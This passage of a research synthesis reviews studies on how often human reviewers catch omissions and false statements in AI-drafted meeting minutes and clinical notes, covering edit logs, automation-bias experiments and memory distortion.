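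| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists, 100 reports | Other parts of the report | 64 planted errors | 42–92% of omissions |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors, 569 texts | Medical knowledge and the rest of the text | At most one planted error per text | Correct verdict on 80% and 72% of texts |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 students, 26 videos | The news article | An editor's judgement | No detection rate; 26 AI problems reached the editor |
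| Zhou and colleagues, first review | Transcriptionists, 217 notes | Audio | Researchers' transcript | At least 91% of clinically significant errors |
| Zhou and colleagues, second review | 144 physicians, the same notes | Probably memory and patient records | Researchers' transcript | At least 49% of those remaining |

Individual reviewers differ almost as much as the studies do. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians found between 20% and 70% of the errors under the same instructions, and the radiologists found between about half and more than 90%. A study with two or three reviewers could easily have had a very different average with other reviewers, so the gap between 30% for patient messages and 50% for summaries may not mean much. Experience seems to explain part of the variation among the radiologists, but it can't fully explain the variation among the clinicians, since the one who found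 20% was also qualified.

Access to the source probably helps. The physicians without it did worst, the clinicians with it found about half of the omissions, and the transcriptionists, who had the audio, removed nearly every important error. However, none of these studies compared reviewers with and without the source on the same drafts. The radiologists did well with only the report, because the planted errors often conflicted with something else on the page. Nothing in the museum's minutes conflicts with "by 31 October", so a reviewer without the recording or transcript would have to remember that nobody had set a date.

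The kind of error matters at least as much, and it is the main reason to be cautious about the speech-recognition result. Zhou and colleagues' software wrote "cereal" for "serial" and turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated". The text averaged 7.4 errors per hundred words, so a transcriptionist could easily see that it needed correcting. A language model writes fluently, so its errors look like the rest of the text. Shen and colleagues' readers also found less conspicuous errors harder to detect. Two residents each found only a third of the errors in a miscellaneous group that included wrong dates and units, which are also common mistakes in minutes.

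The transcriptionists also had a simpler task than someone checking a summary. Each dictated sentence has one correct version, and they could listen to the recording until they were sure of it. A person checking a summary has to decide whether a paraphrase is fair and whether a missing point should have been included. Even checking dictation is hard to do perfectly. When two of Zhou and colleagues' annotators marked the same 33 notes, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, though most of the disputed errors were minor.

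None of the studies varied how much time reviewers had, so the effect of time is unknown. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians spent more than eleven minutes on each review, including the editing, and still missed half of the omissions. The dictations averaged less than six minutes, so listening to a whole one was practical, but meetings are much longer. The average transcript in Kirstein and colleagues' collection has 9,070 words. A reviewer who spent 8.4 seconds on each sentence would need almost an hour and a half to work through it, assuming 15 words to a sentence. Few secretaries would spend that long on every meeting, and one who did might still miss half of the omissions.

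A separate reviewer may notice errors that the author misses. The newsroom's editor found problems that the students had performed on camera, and the transcriptionists outperformed the physicians who had dictated the notes. But the transcriptionists were trained professionals and had the audio, while the physicians received only the errors that a professional had already missed, which were presumably harder to find. A fair test would give the author and an outsider the same uncorrected drafts and the same materials.

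Reviewers probably also catch more errors in a test than they would in ordinary work. The radiologists, and the doctors in the study by Ben Abacha and colleagues, knew they were looking for errors, and about half of their documents had one. A secretary whose last five drafts were fine has less reason to read the sixth closely. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by examining notes from ordinary work, where they found the unfilled question marks.

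A reasonable starting guess is that a secretary who checks draft minutes against a transcript will find about half of the omissions. This guess is based mainly on results from three clinicians, and a particular secretary could find many more or far fewer. The 91% reduction is a better guide to what a trained person can do with a short recording and a word-for-word standard.

### Whether reviewers miss omissions more than false statements

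O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Anna, for example, would have to notice that Daniel's vote was missing.

The experiments do not show a clear difference between how often reviewers catch omissions and how often they catch false statements. The physicians reviewing patient messages caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians, working without flags, highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the false statements. These figures measure different things, since a highlight shows only that the clinician noticed a gap, while a rewrite may remove a false statement by accident. Still, neither study suggests that people find most false statements but few omissions. Fox and colleagues ran no human test themselves, so they conclude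 only cautiously that people miss omissions "but not selectively".

The other studies provide weaker evidence about omissions than they seem to. Many of the omissions that Shen and colleagues counted were missing words, and a report with "fracture" instead of "no fracture" contains a false statement in the sense used for minutes. Zhou and colleagues also counted deleted words. The transcriptionists removed about 94% of these deletions and about 95% of the other errors, while the physicians removed 24% of the remaining deletions and 32% of the other remaining errors. This is weak evidence that omissions are harder to catch for someone who reads without the audio, but a dropped agenda item, unlike most dropped words, doesn't leave a damaged sentence behind.

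The instructions may explain why the clinicians did as well with omissions as with false statements. Bedi and colleagues told them to go through the source, which is the slow part of the job, and highlight what was missing. A secretary told only to check the draft may never open the transcript, and would then have to rely on notes or memory to notice omissions. None of these studies compared the two instructions.

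Even if reviewers are equally good at finding omissions and false statements, most of the errors they miss could still be omissions. If three-quarters of the errors in a draft are omissions, as in the simulated test of five ambient scribes, a reviewer who finds half of each kind leaves three omissions for every false statement.

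## Records of what reviewers change in real use

Most organisations have no list of the errors in their drafts, so they cannot measure what share of errors reviewers catch. But if they keep both the draft and the released text, software can compare the two and list every change. Researchers have done this with tens of thousands of clinical notes from ordinary work, and with speeches in the Icelandic parliament. The list includes changes to text that was already correct and omits errors the reviewer missed.

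### How edit distance works

Edit distance is a count of the changes needed to turn the draft into the released text. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, describe the classic version, Levenshtein distance, as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that will do this. Studies of editing often count words instead. The software lines up the two texts in the way that needs the fewest changes, counts the substitutions (*S*), insertions (*I*) and deletions (*D*), and divides by the number of words (*N*):

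edit distance = (*S* + *I* + *D*) / *N* × 100%.

Suppose Ruth told the museum committee that the building should not close during the repairs, and the speech recogniser lost the "not". The draft has twelve words:

> Ruth said that the museum should close while builders fix the wall.

Anna prefers more formal language and releases this:

> Ruth stated that the building should close while contractors repair the wall.

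Eight words match and four are substitutions, so the edit distance is 4/12, or 33%. In Anna's version, Ruth still recommends the opposite of what she said. Inserting only "not" would have corrected the sentence with one change in twelve words, an edit distance of 8%, which is a quarter of Anna's.

Moving text also distorts the count. If Anna moves a paragraph without altering it, a simple edit distance can count all its words as deleted in one place and inserted in another. Devatine and Abraham propose a measure based on file compression, in which a passage that already appears in the draft adds very little to the total. They had four accounting experts each correct 200 AI-written answers using reference texts. When the comparison took those texts into account, the new measure had a correlation of 0.81 with editing time, against 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and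 colleagues, 2026) gives factual corrections more weight than superficial ones. Its measure had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time on a different set of writing logs, where Levenshtein distance again had 0.59.

These are better measures of effort, which is what both teams wanted. They wouldn't help with Anna's sentence, because she didn't add the missing "not", so there is no edit to weight.

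### Editors at the Icelandic parliament

*Manual Post-Editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (Fong, Borsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at the Althingi that predates today's language models. Normally, contractors type up each speech from the audio, and the parliament's editors then prepare it for publication. In the trial, a speech recogniser replaced the contractors, and the editors corrected its drafts of 239 speeches, about eleven and a half hours of talk.

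The average edit distance between the recogniser's draft and the published speech was 24.2%, compared with 20.1% between the draft and a contractor's transcript of the same speech. The difference roughly measures how much the editors changed beyond correcting misheard words, though the contractors had also tidied the text a little. The editors also fixed the speakers' grammar and added context.

Editing took 3.26 times as long as the speech itself, compared with 2.66 times for contractors' transcripts the following week. Fong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

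editing time / speech time = 2.56 + 0.03 × edit distance (in %).

Extrapolated to a perfect draft, this line gives more than two and a half minutes of editing per minute of speech, which suggests that most of the time went on reading. The correlation between edit distance and editing time per word was 0.33, so edit distance accounted for about 11% of the variation. Editors also looked up bills mentioned in speeches, split speeches into paragraphs and listened again to difficult passages. A speech with few changes could therefore have had a slow and careful review.

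Edit distance was a better guide to what the editors thought of a draft. They graded 70% of the drafts with a low edit distance as good and 1% as bad, compared with 18% good and 21% bad for those with a high edit distance. Fong and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained in the published speeches.

Published parliamentary speeches, like minutes, are part of a meeting's official record, but they stay close to the speaker's words. The editors, like the transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' study, therefore had far fewer decisions to make about what to include than reviewers of minutes do.

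### The content of clinicians' edits

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 notes from clinics at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers used software to find 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in the notes, then grouped these into 713 edit units. Each unit was the shortest run of sentences that contained a complete edit. Eight coders labelled every unit by subject.

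| Subject of the edit | Edit units | Share of the 713 units |
|---|---|---|
| Orders (procedures, tests and lab work) | 285 | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 216 | 30.3% |
| Prescriptions | 195 | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 185 | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 135 | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 127 | 17.8% |
| Terminology | 83 | 11.6% |
| Names and personal details | 63 | 8.8% |
| Style | 51 | 7.2% |

The 40.0% is the share of edited passages that related to an order, not a share of notes, words or errors. Passages had almost two labels on average, so the percentages add up to far more than 100%. The terminology and style rows each combine two labels, and a passage with both counts twice. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they left a draft unchanged.

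The labels also show the topic of an edit, not whether the draft was wrong. For example, changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as a symptom edit, although the original may have been true. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. Some edits do look like factual corrections, such as changing a hospital admission to an emergency department visit.

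The share of style edits was small partly because the style label covered only politeness and degree of certainty. No label covered shortening or rearranging text, which the clinicians often did. More than half of the style edits changed how certain a statement was, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". In minutes, a similar edit could turn "the committee agreed" into "the committee was inclined to agree", which most members would consider a change of substance.

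Larger counts from the same health system suggest that much of the editing is cutting. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 drafted sections with their final versions, using a dictionary that pairs everyday medical terms with clinical ones. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%. Clinical terms would have become more common if the clinicians had mainly been translating patients' words into medical language. Only about 1.2% of the deletions of everyday terms were direct swaps, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure".

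*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 62,811 sections. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, added 165,939 and replaced 52,542. Some heavily rewritten sentences may be counted as both a deletion and an addition. The count also excludes sections with no final text, which may include drafts that clinicians rejected completely.

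Clinicians in an emergency department mostly added text to the AI's drafts. According to *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. The median per note was 50 words added and none deleted. The additions may have filled omissions or recorded things nobody said during the consultation. Whether reviewers mainly cut or add probably depends on how long the drafts are and what the organisation expects the document to contain.

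### Which sections and which people

The assessment and plan, where the clinician records what is probably wrong and what will happen next, is the part of a clinical note most like the decisions and actions in minutes. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that this section was the most intensively edited in their earlier count of edits.

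In Cho and colleagues' study, clinicians removed an average of 18.75 everyday terms from each history section, which tells the patient's story, and 13.24 from each assessment and plan. They added an average of 9.21 clinical terms to each assessment and plan, but only 5.02 to each history. They seem to have trimmed the history and put more of their own wording into the conclusions. A secretary reviewing minutes might well do the same, cutting the discussion and rewording the resolutions.

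Reviewers differ widely in how much they change. Cho and colleagues used software to sort 207 clinicians into three groups by how much they changed the vocabulary of their drafts. It put 175 of them (84.5%) in a moderate group and 28 (13.5%) in a group that made very large changes. The other four (1.9%) had no measured change in any section. They may still have reviewed their drafts, since a count of medical terms could miss a corrected date or an inserted "not".

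### Why clinicians edit

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they edit notes, and showed them examples of edits. Twenty-six said they edited to make notes more professional or quicker to read, 25 to add the detail their specialty needs, and 25 to meet billing, coding or legal requirements. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. These are counts of clinicians rather than edits, and the examples may have prompted some of the answers.

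Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. In another case, a nurse came into the room to talk about a different patient's chemotherapy, and the software included that conversation in the note.

Other edits protected the clinician. One interviewee had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of saying it was not lupus, in case the diagnosis later changed. A company secretary might soften a sentence about a risky decision for the same reason. A log would record this edit the same way as a correction, even if the new sentence was further from what the directors had said.

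Several clinicians had also changed how they spoke to have less to edit. If a patient pointed to a rash, they said aloud which arm it was on. Similarly, Ruth could read out the names of those voting against a motion at the museum, which would put Daniel's silent vote on the recording.

Reviewers also add information that the software never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Actionable Feedback* that 45.6% of notes contain at least one such edit. They examined assessment and plan sections from 30,000 consultations recorded with a product made by Abridge, and all but one of them are affiliated with the company. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 and agreed with 80%. The estimate is the product of those two percentages. Because the check was so small, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about a third to a half. The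 estimate also leaves out any notes with such edits that the model failed to flag.

Even at the lower figure, the number of edits would be a poor estimate of the number of errors. If Anna adds a planning application's reference number that nobody read out, she improves the minutes, but the draft was already a fair account of the recording.

### A pilot that collected ratings and edits

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly about errors. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts (4.7%) for four kinds of error and scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent harm if left uncorrected).

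| Error | Notes | Notes with severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark misreported or wrongly included | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About 84% of the errors had a severity of 1 to 3. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, such as an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan. Physicians gave 242 notes (68%) a perfect score. They were judging their own consultations, typically about four hours later, so any error they missed would not have been counted.

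The physicians also largely chose which notes they rated. Taylor and colleagues asked each of them to rate ten notes on each of two days within three weeks, but most rated fewer than 20, and the median was 11. A physician might be more likely to rate a note that had annoyed them, or might skip a bad one because fixing it had used up their time. If physicians were twice as likely to rate a faulty note as a good one, the 32% of rated notes with a reported error would imply a true rate of only 19%. If they were half as likely, the true rate would be 48%. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, so they may have been unusually keen on the software. Selecting the notes at random would have avoided the first problem, if the physicians had rated all of them.

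The vendor supplied edit percentages for 960 of the notes. The median was 9.0%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues describe these as percentages of AI-generated words changed, but the vendor's formula also counts additions and divides by the length of the final note. A physician who left a 300-word draft untouched and added 100 words would score 25%.

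Reviewers can edit a draft heavily even when it has few errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 notes they rated, yet the median edit percentage for their specialty was 34.4%, about four times the figure for family doctors. They probably rewrote drafts they considered accurate, though there were only three of them and the edit figure comes from 21 notes that may not be the ones they rated.

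### What an unedited draft means

A reviewer who corrects two errors may have found both errors in a draft that had two, or only two of the ten in a worse draft. The log shows two corrections in both cases, and *ed*, in the notation used earlier, is 2. But the first document goes out with no errors and the second with eight. You can't work out *e* and *d* separately from the log, and in practice you can't even get *ed* until someone sorts the corrections from the changes of style.

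If the 143 unedited notes in the Davis pilot were as likely as the rated notes to contain a serious error, about eight of them went into the record with one. The number could be close to zero if the physicians left the notes alone because they had read them and found nothing wrong.

Editing time doesn't settle the question either. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 93 seconds at a Swedish healthcare provider, with no significant fall as clinicians gained experience. O'Kane and colleagues cite an average of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations. But the Swedish figure runs from the first change to the last, so it leaves out any reading before or after. It also excludes 138,196 notes with no recorded editing time. Clinicians may have used these unchanged, edited them later in the medical record system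 or discarded them. Sanmark and colleagues, some of whom work for the vendor, could not tell which.

Logs are more useful for spotting changes over time. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that physicians have become less vigilant. If a secretary who usually makes ten changes to a draft begins making one, the software may have improved or the secretary may have stopped reading closely. Someone would have to check a few released minutes against the recordings to find out.

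An organisation that wants a log of what reviewers change in its minutes has to save the draft before anyone edits it. Clifford Chance advises deleting AI summaries once the board has approved the minutes, so an organisation that follows this advice would have to compare the two versions before deleting the summary. Someone should also label each change as a false statement corrected, an omission filled, outside information added or wording changed.

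The corrections that members request at the next meeting are a partial record of what the first reviewer missed, which is an advantage minutes have over clinical notes. If a secretary corrects six errors in a draft and members then find two more, the draft had at least eight errors and the secretary found at most 75% of them.

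## Experiments on why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

If Anna doesn't correct "by 31 October" in the museum's minutes, she may have skipped the line or read it and believed it. The edit log looks the same in both cases. In an experiment, researchers can vary how much time or effort a correction takes, or what the reviewer knows about the text, and count how many wrong passages get through.

Much of this work concerns automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. To show automation bias, researchers need to compare reviewers who see the machine's answer with similar people who don't. A missed error alone is not enough, because tired people also miss errors in text that a colleague wrote.

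### How a wrong line gets past the reviewer

The draft gives Anna an answer before she has thought about the question. If she were writing the minutes herself, she would ask when the quotes were due and find that nobody had said. Reading the draft, she only asks whether 31 October looks wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. Forming a view first could lead to more accurate decisions.

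Checking a suggestion also takes more effort than accepting it. Anna would have to search the whole transcript to confirm that nobody mentioned a date. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

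Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent and confident, and that people trying to finish a task seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) suggests that confident wording persuades people because a person who is confidently wrong loses credibility. Confidence is therefore some evidence of knowledge in a person, but software writes just as confidently when it is wrong.

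*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw a language model's explanation beside an AI answer relied on the answer more, and found fewer of its errors, than people who had only the source document.

Finally, a run of good drafts gives the reviewer less reason to check the next one. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described handing work over "once I know it is doing a good job". Another became careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes such lapses to people giving less of their limited attention to a system they expect to work.

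Because the interviews relied on recollection, Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was correct, contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or visibly failed those checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident, sometimes because they ran only general checks and sometimes because they misread evidence of the defect. Most errors in minutes are also hidden, since no automatic check fails when a draft contains an invented date, and a reviewer who misses such an error will remember the draft as a good one.

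### Accepting a false statement and missing an omission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. Bengio and colleagues note that people in aviation and monitoring work act on wrong advice from an automated system and also overlook problems it fails to flag. At the museum, Anna makes the first mistake if she accepts the invented date, and the second if she doesn't notice that Daniel's vote is missing.

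Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes the same distinction for legal documents drafted with AI. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot be enough, "even in principle", because a lawyer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Anna can avoid some of the comparable work by using her notes and the agenda.

Reviewers may make the two mistakes about equally often, as in the planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, but the remedies probably differ. If Anna were more suspicious of the draft, she might question the date, but suspicion alone would not reveal that a vote was missing. Most of the experiments below test whether people accept wrong suggestions and provide little evidence about omissions.

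### Checking figures that an AI suggested

The largest of these experiments is by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They started from research on dependent verification, in which one person checks another's coding of survey answers and can see the code the first person chose. Lyberg and colleagues (2012) had identified four principles that explain why such checkers make mistakes:

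- People try to save mental effort, so they accept a suggestion without examining it fully.
- They use shortcuts, such as a first impression, instead of assessing each case.
- Their liking for a source, or trust in it, can override their reasoning.
- They expect a system to be logical, so they assume there is a reason for what it produces.

The last principle would apply if Anna assumed that software was unlikely to make up a date, so someone must have mentioned 31 October. Beck and colleagues did not test this principle. They designed a test for each of the other three and another for whether money helps.

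The 2,784 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific, each checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure for one year and emissions category, labelled as coming from an AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones. Undercorrection was the share of wrong suggestions a participant accepted, and overcorrection was the share of right ones they rejected.

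The researchers used a 2 × 2 × 2 design, varying three factors with two levels each and randomly assigning people to the eight combinations.

| What varied | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one | With the requirement: fewer corrections, more undercorrection, less overcorrection, and accuracy of 68% instead of 66% |
| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
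| Whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful difference |

The abstract says that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (*p* = 0.028), though readers could easily take the abstract to mean that it made the checking worse. When Beck and colleagues controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared but did not reverse. Bengio and colleagues repeat the finding about fewer corrections but not the one about accuracy.

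The two results are compatible because "engagement" here means the number of corrections, and many of the corrections people stopped making were unnecessary. Suppose the requirement raises undercorrection by *u* percentage points and lowers overcorrection by *o*. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy changes by

(3*o* − 4*u*) / 7.

If people had simply become more willing to accept everything, *o* and *u* would be equal and accuracy would have fallen. For accuracy to rise by two points, overcorrection must have fallen by nearly five points, plus enough to offset any rise in undercorrection.

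People who had to enter the correct figure may have gone back to the table and found that the AI's figure was right after all. Or they may have dropped their weaker doubts because acting on them took more work. The published results fit both explanations.

Reviewers of minutes usually work under this requirement. To reject "31 October", Anna has to delete it or find the right date. If the experiment's result holds for minutes, she will make fewer needless changes but leave more false statements in place, and a committee might well mind the false statements more. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. Anna could mark every doubtful line for Ruth to settle, although the experiment did not test this arrangement.

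### Who accepted the wrong figures

An accuracy of 66% to 68% is modest, because someone could have scored 57% by rejecting all seven suggestions without looking at them. Accepting them all would have scored 43%.

Participants caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. If the four wrong suggestions included one of each type, participants accepted about a third of them on average. On one table, where the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, only 21% answered correctly. These last two results probably reflect missing knowledge more than trust in AI. A secretary who doesn't know what repointing is could accept "repainting"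 for the same reason.

People spent about as long on tables with wrong suggestions (54 seconds on average) as on tables with correct ones (55 seconds). After adjustment for other characteristics, people who took longer over the whole task accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also rejected more correct ones.

Beck and colleagues describe participants' attitudes to AI as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of the three things they varied. About a week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong suggestions, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. Participants who had not answered the questions performed much like those who favoured AI.

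The sceptics' results are not enough reason to have a sceptic review the minutes. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Most of the scored suggestions were also wrong, which favoured the sceptics. Suppose instead that a draft has 30 statements, three of them false, and that one reviewer is ten percentage points more likely than another to change any statement, true or false. On average, the first reviewer will catch 0.3 more false statements and change 2.7 more true ones. Many of those changes would only reword a true sentence, but some could introduce errors.

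### First impressions and bonuses

Beck and colleagues expected people who saw three wrong suggestions at the start to become more suspicious, and people who saw three right ones to relax, but neither happened. They cite an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that people's experience of an AI tool affected how much they bid to use it. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

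The results probably differ partly because Anthis and colleagues told people how often the tool had failed, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had to work out whether the first suggestions were wrong. Anyone who missed those errors had no reason to become suspicious. The teams also measured different things, since a bid shows whether someone wants to use a tool, not how carefully they would check its work.

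Participants lowered their bids by only $0.06 when the success rate fell from 90% to 50%, even though the failures were pointed out to them. If they expected the same rate in their own attempts, the fall would have made a chance at $0.50 worth $0.20 less. A secretary usually gets much less feedback than this, because nobody reports how many errors the last set of minutes contained.

The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment was probably too small to show whether incentives matter. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5p, on top of a fee of £1.95. The researchers also suggest that people may already have been doing their best on a hard task. A secretary's incentives are different, since an embarrassing mistake in the minutes could damage their reputation.

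The biggest limitation is that every participant saw a suggestion. Without a group that read the tables unaided, Beck and colleagues can't separate the accepted errors caused by automation bias from those participants would have made anyway. The participants were also crowdworkers with no connection to the companies, and ten tables may be too few to bore them.

### Whether people edit AI text differently

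Knowing that an AI wrote a text should lead reviewers to change less of it if they defer to machines, and more if they distrust them. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* using abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. They analysed the work of 297 people with a background in computer science, each of whom edited three abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some edited human-written abstracts and others edited versions by GPT-4o, and only half knew which kind they had. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their three abstracts.

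| Abstract | Average characters changed, source hidden | Average characters changed, source known |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written | 245 | 211 |

When nobody knew the source, people changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI's abstracts. They also rated these abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68). People who found an abstract readable tended to edit it less, so they can edit AI text lightly just because it reads well, without any belief about machines.

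Knowing the source reduced editing of the human abstracts, perhaps because people were reluctant to rewrite an expert's work. Editing of the AI abstracts fell less, and that fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.176). The paper concludes that people edited AI abstracts more extensively when they knew the source, but its averages do not support this. A "drafted by AI" label may therefore do little to make a secretary edit more. Blanchard and colleagues' review similarly found that general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

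The amount of editing varied between participants. Those with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones when they didn't know the source. Among people who knew they had an AI abstract, those willing to use AI for their own writing changed less than those who were unwilling. This resembles the effect of attitudes in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

Hazra and colleagues measured how much editors changed the abstracts but did not count factual errors, so light editing may have been appropriate for a good abstract. When editors did not know the source, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence about how fluency affects editing than about whether people accept false statements.

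### Experts doing their own work

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The first count should probably be ten, because the list repeats one study and omits two that the discussion includes. Most of the studies concern AI recommendations for decisions, such as diagnoses, rather than correcting text.

Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the disagreement to differences in who took part and what tasks they did. Of the ten studies that found automation bias, five used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. The other three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own work.

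This is good evidence that results from crowdworkers exaggerate the problem for professionals. But a count of studies is a poor guide to the size of the effect, and a small study can easily miss a modest one. In many of the studies that found bias, participants also had to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. A reviewer of minutes is checking something that has already happened, which should make automation bias less likely.

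Experts can miss errors even when they aren't especially deferential to machines. In Zhou and colleagues' study, physicians signed notes on their own patients, and some left the transcriptionist's question marks in place. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that searching through text or images is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

The usual reviewer of minutes is closer to the experts than to the crowdworkers. Anna attended the meeting, knows the people and will have to face the committee if the minutes are wrong. She probably knows that Priya handles the money and would question a line that gave Priya's job to Tom. Beck and colleagues' results probably overstate how often she would accept wrong suggestions about things she knows this well.

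Anna has less of an advantage on technical subjects. She may know no more about mortar than a crowdworker knows about emissions rules, and Tom would be better at checking that line. Her motivation may also fade if minutes are a small part of her job and nobody complains about them. An assistant who did not attend the meeting and tidies up the draft for a committee they have never met is much more like the crowdworkers.

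## Whether people who attended can check minutes from memory

Anna's main advantage over a crowdworker is that she was at the meeting. When the draft gives 31 October as the deadline for the quotes, she can try to remember whether anyone said so. But she has already read the date, and her memory is a useful check only if reading the draft hasn't changed what she remembers. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly by testing memory of accidents and crimes, and several recent experiments have used AI-written text.

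### The misinformation effect

People who receive wrong information about an event often remember the event differently afterwards, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes two of the early experiments. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to report broken glass, although the film showed none.

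In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published a series of experiments in which 1,242 people watched slides of a car accident involving a pedestrian. Those who later received misleading information, such as a mention of a yield (give way) sign where the slides had shown a stop sign, did worse on a recognition test. The effect was larger when the information came just before the test than when it came straight after the slides.

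Source memory, the memory of where information came from, may be part of the explanation. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main theory, which is that people infer the source of a memory from features such as visual detail and context. When these features are weak, people rely on how familiar the memory feels or how easily it comes to mind. A week after the meeting, Anna might clearly remember "31 October" and think Ruth said it, when she had read it in the draft.

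### A car, a pedestrian and a road sign

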